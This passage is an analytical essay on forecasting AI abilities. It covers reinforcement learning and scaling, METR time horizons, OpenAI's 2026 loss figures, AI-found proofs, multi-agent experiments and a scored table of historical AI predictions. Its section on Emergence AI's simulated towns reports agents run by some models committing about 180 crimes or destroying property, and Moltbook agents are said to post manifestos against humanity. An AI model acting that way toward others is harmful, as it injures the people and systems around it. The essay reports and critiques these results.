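There is strong evidence that reflection appeared before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which made it common and useful. Reflection still counts as emergent under the broad definition, since nobody specified it in pretraining either, although the pretraining data included a great deal of text in which people correct themselves.

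Whether training creates an ability or only elicits it also matters less as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step of a 200-step proof right with probability 0.9, it will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Even if that counts as a hidden ability, nobody could use it or detect it in a test.

### Does reinforcement learning vindicate scale?

Supporters of scale could point out that reinforcement learning also uses computing power. OpenAI had published curves showing that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for this training and to answer each question. On this view, a limit to the gains from pretraining would not matter, because researchers had found something else to scale.

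This defence makes the claim much harder to refute. It replaces "more parameters and text will produce mathematical reasoning", which could have failed, with "more computing, used in some way that researchers have yet to find, will produce mathematical reasoning". The new claim can fail only if every method does. The fairest verdict on those who forecast that larger pretrained models would reach this level is "right for another reason". Brown and colleagues had recommended reinforcement learning in the GPT-3 paper, so their verdict should be "right", though they gave no date.

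The size of the gain supports this. R1-Zero's score rose from 16 to 71 per cent. By DeepSeek's figures, its training took about 100,000 hours of processor time, less than 4 per cent of the 2.8 million used for the model it started from. Under the 2020 scaling law, adding 4 per cent to pretraining compute lowers the loss by about 0.2 per cent, and nobody would expect so small a change to raise the score that much.

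But the method depended on earlier scaling. DeepSeek's researchers first tried reinforcement learning on much smaller models and got no meaningful improvement on the contest. The formula suggests that this happened because the model learns nothing about which steps lead to a correct answer when every answer in a batch is wrong and gets the same reward. A batch of 16 has a 93 per cent chance of including a correct answer if the model solves the problem 15.6 per cent of the time, but under 2 per cent if it solves it once in a thousand attempts. A gradual improvement in pretraining can therefore determine whether the next method works.

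Progress on many benchmarks sped up when laboratories adopted these methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was an index of unusual programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning had not focused on. Nostalgebraist later pointed out in a LessWrong comment that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If a new method caused both changes, a forecaster would have needed to know when each company would adopt it, which no scaling curve could have shown.

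### How long a task can a model do?

By 2025 models were saturating benchmarks so quickly that forecasters needed a measure with no maximum score. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, proposed one in March of that year. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to a model's success rate as the tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time people take to do the task, not the time the model spends on it.

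METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. If that trend continued, models would manage tasks that take a person a month between late 2028 and early 2031. METR added that the recent data fitted a doubling time closer to four months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months gives a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, while doubling every four months gives about 32 hours.

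In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a measured figure of up to 27 hours for November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027, more than a year before METR's original range begins. The forecast from the long trend looks too cautious, but its date has not yet arrived.

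Shorter-range forecasts missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over 2 hours. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than before but not a jump.

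Cotra, by contrast, underestimated progress. She published forecasts for the year in mid-January 2026, and by early March she thought her time horizon figure was clearly too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put the new pace of growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

Equal multiples on this scale represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because some of the earlier growth was easy, the old trend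 is a poor guide to later years. The recent acceleration is also more impressive because it took place on the harder part of the scale.

### The fall in loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. Pachocki argued that companies should use loss as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, which is also called log-perplexity. As in the GPT-4 forecast, OpenAI measured loss on its own unpublished code.

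According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics about 0.76. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40 per cent, and the later model 47 per cent. This difference is more important than it looks because it applies to every token in a program or a proof.

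In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line from February would have given an expected fall of less than 0.02 by November, while the second line gives almost 0.12.

The sharp bend may mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), proposed a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the bend reflects a delay followed by catching up, and there is no reason to expect the steeper line to last. According to Don't Worry About the Vase,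 the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss.

A change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens could have had such an effect. If a new tokenizer packs more text into each token, the loss per token goes up even when the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. If they don't, pretraining improved more before 2026 than the graph shows. That would make the bend less sharp but would not explain the fall after it.

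OpenAI's post also forecast "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, loss would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old one. The forecast gives a loss threshold but doesn't specify the abilities, so it is too vague to score. The post also said that AI could conceivably produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Because it said "conceivably", a lack of such advances that year would not refute it.

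Yudkowsky commented on the graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That seems right. Du and colleagues had found a loss at which models start to pass exams only by looking at models that already passed them. Nobody appears to have predicted in writing that a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code would be enough for research mathematics.

### Kaplan's objections

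Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief scientist, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that loss is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own curve. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning and companies could manipulate it. He also thought a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

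The first objection matters most to forecasters. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
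| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3 because it lacked their training in long reasoning. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

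These figures do not contradict Du and colleagues, whose match between loss and ability came from pretrained models that had all learned from the same text. Lourie and colleagues cite later work showing that the match holds across changes in size, design and even tokenizer, provided that the pretraining data stays fixed. Companies keep changing that data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training about 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, so more of the progress came from changing the data, which must stay fixed for loss to predict ability best.

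### Proofs and open-ended work

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is intractable. Later that month it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, also appeared that month and was found with the help of AI.

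Critics who had forecast that language models would never reason their way to new mathematics were wrong, but hardly any optimists had predicted that models would do so in 2026. Cotra, who had already moved her dates earlier several times, still expected less in January, ten months before the proofs. She forecast that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided that this forecast had failed, then looked closely and found the case less clear than she had thought.

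Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the results. Several of the new proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that verifies every step. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks like these and on open-ended ones. If they are right, even a smooth trend on verifiable tasks is little help in predicting performance on open-ended ones. Most of the trends forecasters use come from verifiable tasks, because a benchmark needs a scoring rule.

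There is direct evidence of such a gap in software. In a study listed among METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real assignments are messier than METR's tasks and the companies measured them differently, so the exact ratios mean little, but only a very large error in method could explain all of the difference.

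METR's November update included some open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Nobody has yet plotted how fast models are improving at open-ended work, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

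## Claims about groups of AI agents, 2019–2026

Benchmark scores, loss and time horizons mostly describe single models, but some researchers expect abilities to arise when AI systems compete, talk or work together. They expect groups to do things that no member could do alone. Ray had similar hopes for the programs in Tierra, but the agents in newer groups can learn from experience or hold a conversation.

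### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Each team had one to three agents, which could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each time step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. Agents lost points for straying too far from the arena but received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

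Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together and locked them to make a shelter.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelter.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surfed" it to the shelter.
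6. Hiders locked every box before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Surfing worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them.

In "Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula" (2019), teams of agents playing hide-and-seek clearly developed behaviour that their designers had not specified. The reward depended almost entirely on who could see whom, and two of the strategies surprised the designers. There is also a plausible mechanism, since each successful strategy gives the other team a new problem to solve. But the designers had supplied the boxes, the ramps and the ability to lock them, and fewer strategies appeared when they varied the arena less between games.

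The skills transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues tested the hide-and-seek networks on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, against untrained networks and networks that had been rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek networks did slightly better than both on three tasks. When the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained networks and reached the same final performance, although they had built shelters in millions of games.

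Interaction mattered mainly for training, since each agent learned the skills itself. Hiders did learn to divide the work by fetching separate boxes. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a single hider. That is a modest gain for three times as many agents, though some games had only a few boxes to lock.

The researchers hoped that agents could eventually learn an unbounded number of useful skills through this kind of competition, but they thought this arena would probably produce nothing beyond the six strategies. As in Tierra, there were no new behaviors left to reward.

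### A town of language-model agents

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, used ChatGPT to run 25 characters in a simulated town for two days of game time. They wrote a paragraph about each character's job and relationships. They also specified that Isabella wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, Sam was running for mayor and Maria had a crush on Klaus. Their software recorded each character's experiences, retrieved the memories that were most recent, important and relevant, and prompted the model to draw conclusions and make plans.

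The researchers did not script what followed. Isabella invited people and decorated the cafe, and Maria asked Klaus to the party. The number of characters who knew about the party rose from one to 13, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy from one to eight. Of the 12 characters invited, five came. Three of the others had conflicting plans, and four said they were interested but never planned to go.

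The spread of the news was emergent in the broad sense, but it was also what one would expect from a model trained on human writing, in which people who plan parties usually invite their friends. Park and colleagues aimed for believable behaviour, and 100 human judges found the characters' answers less believable when the characters lacked access to parts of their memory. Park and colleagues did not test whether one model writing for all 25 characters would have produced an equally convincing town, so the experiment does not show what the interaction between characters added.

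### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion based on crustaceans and posted manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

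Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were directing the agents. The agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, so Li reasoned that human prompting would disturb the rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the mean gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but scores 1.3.

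Li classed 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (scores above 1). Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the site, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The posts about consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency began with irregular posters. Agents' talk of "my human" echoed the site's own instructions.

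However, irregular timing is weak evidence of a human author. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it or because its owner's laptop shut down. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 acted irregularly, but with typical gaps of under four minutes, too short for a person to keep up. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied Li's upper cutoff to a different sample and classed only 20.1 per cent as human-influenced. A method that combined several timing features flagged 8.8 per cent.

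Li's main check on the method is also doubtful. A 44-hour shutdown reset every agent's login, and irregular posters made up 88 per cent of those active in the first six hours afterwards. Li takes this as confirmation, because people had to reconnect their agents by hand. But this contradicts Li's explanation for a later rise in regular posters, which is that these agents needed no manual help and returned before the human operators did.

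People could also shape an agent's posts through instructions written in advance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. An agent that posted religious messages exactly on schedule could still be following its owner's instruction to start a religion.

The agents' responses to one another's posts are better evidence about whether a society was forming. Li found that about 94 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1 per cent of the time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no lasting leaders or shared points of reference. Tens of thousands of agents produced a great deal of text, but there is little sign that interaction gave them any new ability.

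### Emergence AI's simulated towns

In 2026, Emergence AI, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, ran a more controlled experiment. The company's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five towns of ten agents each, with the same roles and starting conditions but different models. Agents could vote on proposals, lost energy over time and had more than 120 software tools. The table combines results from *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), Gizmodo and Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026).

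| Model | Agents left | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No recorded crimes |
| Gemini | 10 | Conflict, and destruction of property towards the end |
| A mixture | 3 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little violence |
| Grok | 0, within four days | About 180 crimes |

These results are weak evidence for ranking the models. Emergence AI ran each set-up several times but took its figures from one run that it considered representative. If every town had the same 40 per cent chance of losing all its agents, regardless of its model, exactly two of the five would do so about 35 per cent of the time. Luck is less likely to explain the difference between no crimes and 180, but Gizmodo noted that the experiment did not seem to define a crime. The towns also had no working law enforcement. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, agents could report a crime, but the report had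 no effect.

The company's technical paper, *Emergence World* (2026), presents the platform as a way to study how an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. That is a reasonable question, but answering it would take many mixed towns. The experiment also measured whether towns survived, not whether ten agents could solve problems that one could not.

### One agent or many for the same compute

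Comparing a group of agents with a single agent is useful to a forecaster when both have the same resources. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) recommends using the best single agent for this comparison and including the resources the group uses to write and read messages in its total. Five agents that debate for three rounds make about 15 model calls, so if they beat a single answer, the reason may be the extra calls rather than the debate.

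*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. An updated version covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. The table gives average success rates, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
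| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+81%) | about 55% (+57%) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9%) | about 21% (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+6%) | about 56% (−11%) |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | 27.8% (−19%) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2%) | 44.4% (−15%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39%) | 17.0% (−70%) |

The average change was −0.3 per cent, which is a poor guide to any particular task. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news while others study company filings and operations. The Minecraft tasks are sequences of short steps. A single agent crafted a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the item. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

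Coordination also leaves fewer tokens for each turn. Single agents took about 7 turns per task, while the most elaborate groups took 44. The average budget of 4,800 tokens therefore allowed about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent and 110 for those groups.

Kim and colleagues also report that groups of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Groups of agents working separately failed 63 per cent of tasks and a single agent failed 53 per cent, so failures rose by less than a fifth. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups.

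### Talking or voting

Repeated sampling, the kind of voting that Google used with Minerva, needs no communication between agents. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies to see how often repeated sampling would explain a group's advantage over a single answer. In 123 comparisons, a group beat a single answer and the study also reported a result for repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the group had no advantage over repeated sampling. Many of the original advantages were small enough to be due to chance, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may not hold for other research on agent groups.

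One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, illustrates the problem. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent and a vote among five separate answers 74.7 per cent. Debate improved on a single answer but did worse than a vote without discussion.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups of agents the same number of tokens for reasoning. Across three model families, single agents matched or beat the groups on questions that require linking several facts.

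Debate can make answers worse because agents persuade one another of mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two probabilities. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start the round right, the expected change is

(1 − p)a − pb

This is zero when p = a / (a + b). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the balance point is 0.75. A group that starts at 60 per cent rises to 66 per cent after one round, while one that starts at 85 per cent falls to 81 per cent. The model unrealistically assumes that the probabilities stay the same however many agents agree, but it explains how the same debate could help weak agents and harm strong ones.

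In an experiment with Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, five agents that debated their answers scored 56.7 per cent on a hard exam. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1 per cent and used fewer tokens, though the difference in scores was well within chance. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five separate answers. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore have been misled more often by the debate.

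### Is there a collective ability?

Communication can help agents more when they know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving each of five agents only part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates. The agents chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time when they debated and 7.7 per cent when they voted without debating. Both results were below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and a single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 per cent. On 94 per cent of the questions, at least one debating agent did not mention its private evidence.

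If a group of agents outperforms a single agent because its members have different information, the group may be very useful, for example when two companies cannot share their files. But its success does not show that the group can reason in a way its members cannot. To test that, researchers would have to give a single agent all the group's information, tools and computing power and see whether it still failed.

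The financial results come closest to passing this test, since the groups did far better on the same budget. They probably did better because they divided the work. Each agent could follow one line of research without filling its record with material from the other lines, and a coordinator then combined the findings. This is a real advantage of groups, but the researchers had designed the division of work themselves, and a single agent still completed about a third of the tasks. None of these comparisons establishes that groups gain a new collective ability.

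They do not rule one out for stronger models or larger groups. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested date from 2025, and their largest groups had nine agents. Of the two models they tested at different group sizes, one did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent on software projects was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups, though this does not measure the quality of the software.

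### Predictions that can be scored

The boldest claims are too vague to score. Musk did not say what would follow from the early stages of a singularity, and Baker and colleagues gave no date or amount of training for their claim about an unbounded number of skills. Their narrower expectation that ramp defence would be the last strategy was wrong.

In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Junyou Li and colleagues made a more testable claim, reporting that performance improves as more agents answer separately and vote. Later results support this. In all five studies where Sajjadi Mohammadabadi could compare the two, repeated sampling beat a single answer on average. The verdict is "right", but only for repeated sampling, since the claim does not cover agents that talk to each other. The Minecraft results show that the title is wrong as a slogan for all groups. The finance results show that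 the opposite claim, that groups never beat a single agent on the same budget, is also wrong.

Kim and colleagues proposed that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They derived this threshold from four sets of tasks, then tested it on software repair and computer administration. It held for 15 of the 16 new pairs of models and task sets, so the verdict on this first test is "right". But each result rested on only 20 tasks, with a typical margin of error of 20 percentage points. On the office tasks, where single agents averaged 62.9 per cent, one kind of group still did slightly better than a single agent.

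The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the figure suggests. The researchers derived it from a pattern in which adding agents helped less as single agents improved. They no longer treated that pattern as confirmed after accounting for having only six sets of tasks. The result that held up was that systems tend to do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which would be true even without a threshold.

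## How a forecaster can weigh an appeal to emergence

Past predictions help a forecaster judge a new claim only if the right ones differed from the wrong ones in features that people could have seen at the time. The table compares sixteen predictions on three such features: a named mechanism (or obstacle, if the forecaster predicted failure), a measured trend, and a date or scale.

Two of the cases come from Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and a "baby Newton" only slightly more than that. He guessed 1978 for all this. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected few spectacular results from simulated neurons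 in the next decade or two. Simulations at the time had a few thousand neurons, the brain has billions, and nobody knew how to connect them.

| Claim | Who and when | Mechanism or obstacle | Trend | Date or scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More units sort shapes with fewer errors | Rosenblatt, 1958 | Similar shapes switch on the same units | Curves, checked by simulation | Number of units | Right and on time |
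| A lizard-level machine leads to a Newton | Good, 1962 | None beyond more money | None | 1978 | Wrong |
| Little from simulated neurons for 10–20 years | Shannon, 1963 | Unknown wiring, too few units | None | 1973–1983 | Right |
| Local perceptrons cannot detect connectedness | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | A proof | None needed | Any size | Right |
| Multilayer perceptrons are a sterile extension | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | None | None | None | Wrong |
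| Networks hold 0.15 memories per neuron | Hopfield, 1982 | Falling energy | Simulations | Any size | Right and on time |
| Rules emerge from trained networks | McClelland and colleagues, 1986 | Many clues weighed at once | None | None | Right, after 34 years for language |
| Networks scale badly beyond toy problems | Papert, 1988 | Combined tasks are harder | None | None | Wrong |
| Bodily skills lead a robot to abstract tasks | Brooks and Stein, 1993 | Learning in stages | None | None | Wrong |
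| Loss keeps falling along a curve | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | None | A hundred-millionfold range of compute | GPT-3's compute | Right and on time |
| More hardware and data is not the way forward | Bisk and colleagues, 2020 | Text lacks experience of the world | A few results | None | Wrong |
| The best model scores 12.7% on MATH | Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | None | A few results | June 2022 | Wrong, far too low |
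| Larger models stop gaining much in reasoning | Marcus, 2022 | Loss is not understanding | A few results | None | Wrong |
| GPT-4's success rate on short programs | OpenAI, 2023 | None | Many smaller models | GPT-4's compute | Right and on time |
| Copying follows a warning by 825–1,125 steps | Howe, 2026 | A two-part circuit | 30 training runs | Training steps | Right in 19 of 20 runs, until the training settings changed |
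| Moltbook is the start of the singularity | Musk, 2026 | None | None | None | Too vague to score |

### What the successful predictions had in common

Excluding Musk's remark, eight predictions were right and seven were wrong. The trend column shows the clearest difference. All five forecasters with systematic curves or measurements were right, all three who relied on a few results were wrong, and three of the seven predictions with no trend were right. Naming a mechanism or obstacle mattered less. Six of the ten predictions that named one were right, compared with two of the five that didn't.

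Seven of the nine predictions that gave a date or scale were right, compared with one of the six that gave neither. This apparent advantage reflects how people score such claims more than who forecasts well, because four of those six were denials, and an undated denial can be proved wrong but never confirmed.

If trends made no difference, five predictions drawn at random from the fifteen would all be right about 2 per cent of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence in a random sample, but these cases are hand-picked, and anyone who decides whether a trend was systematic or just "a few results" also knows how the forecast turned out. Kurzweil had decades of computer prices to work from, and his figure for a $1,000 computer in 2019 was still too high by a factor of more than a thousand. The table omits this forecast because it concerned hardware rather than an ability, but another compiler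 might have included it, and then the predictions based on systematic trends would not all have been right.

The five successes were also modest, because each forecaster predicted a quantity that people had already measured, such as loss or the share of programs that work. None used a trend to predict an ability that no machine had yet shown. A good trend is therefore a reason to trust a forecast of the same quantity, but a much weaker reason to trust a forecast of a new ability.

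### Which predictions people remember

Some famous failed predictions are partly legend. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. But as Muehlhauser points out, Simon also wrote in the same passage that he expected people to keep an advantage in work that requires handling rough surroundings flexibly.

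Other predictions never enter the record. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, notes that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. People who collect predictions also tend to overlook claims that something won't happen. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and one collection recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

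Trends can also reflect survivorship bias. A forecaster who looks at twenty benchmarks and presents the smoothest curve has weaker evidence than one who chose a benchmark before seeing the results.

Vague claims can be counted as correct when someone rereads them after the outcome is known. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could converse perfectly in Chinese without understanding a word. This argument sets no limit on what machines can do, yet Armstrong and colleagues extracted three predictions from it and counted two as correct. One was that the symbolic AI of Searle's day would not succeed. That is a fair reading of his complaints about the field, but they made it after symbolic AI had declined. It is safer to have someone who does not know the outcome write down the testable version.

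When an ability arrives by a different route from the one predicted, the forecaster deserves credit for predicting the ability but not the mechanism. Giving each a separate probability helps. If there is a 20 per cent chance that scale alone produces an ability by 2030, and a 25 per cent chance that something else does if scale alone doesn't, the chance of the ability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 per cent. A government preparing for the ability needs the 40 per cent figure, while an investor deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs the 20 per cent figure.

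### What studies of AI prediction add

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt at a larger sample. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong and Sotala reduced to a single year. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years.

They tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. It fit the data poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The idea that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years fit better, since roughly a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead.

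The most quoted result from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) reported that the spreadsheet column meant to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, but the 2014 paper on famous predictions had already repeated the result.

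Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation and found that people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 per cent of their predictions, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. These figures are not enough to tell which group forecasts better. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that optimists are more likely to enter AI, and even more likely to work on AGI. The median dates of the two groups differ by about two decades, but AGI researchers' greater knowledge could also explain some of that gap.

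Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions that had already failed looked like the rest, and inferred that newer ones probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people forecast AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, half of the failed forecasts would be ten-year ones, although these make up only a third of all the forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore look different from the whole set even if the way people make forecasts never changed.

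The sample itself is doubtful. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how a set of 95 predictions shrank to 65 after duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries were removed and a few missing ones added. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of these came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and one series of interviews. So he advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in them. He also warned against assuming that AI has always suffered from the same hype. By his reading, the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, not human-level AI.

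A poll of researchers in the early 1970s supports his caution. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that 26 of the 63 respondents expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, and only one expected it within ten. The boldest public statements of the period were a poor guide to what most researchers thought.

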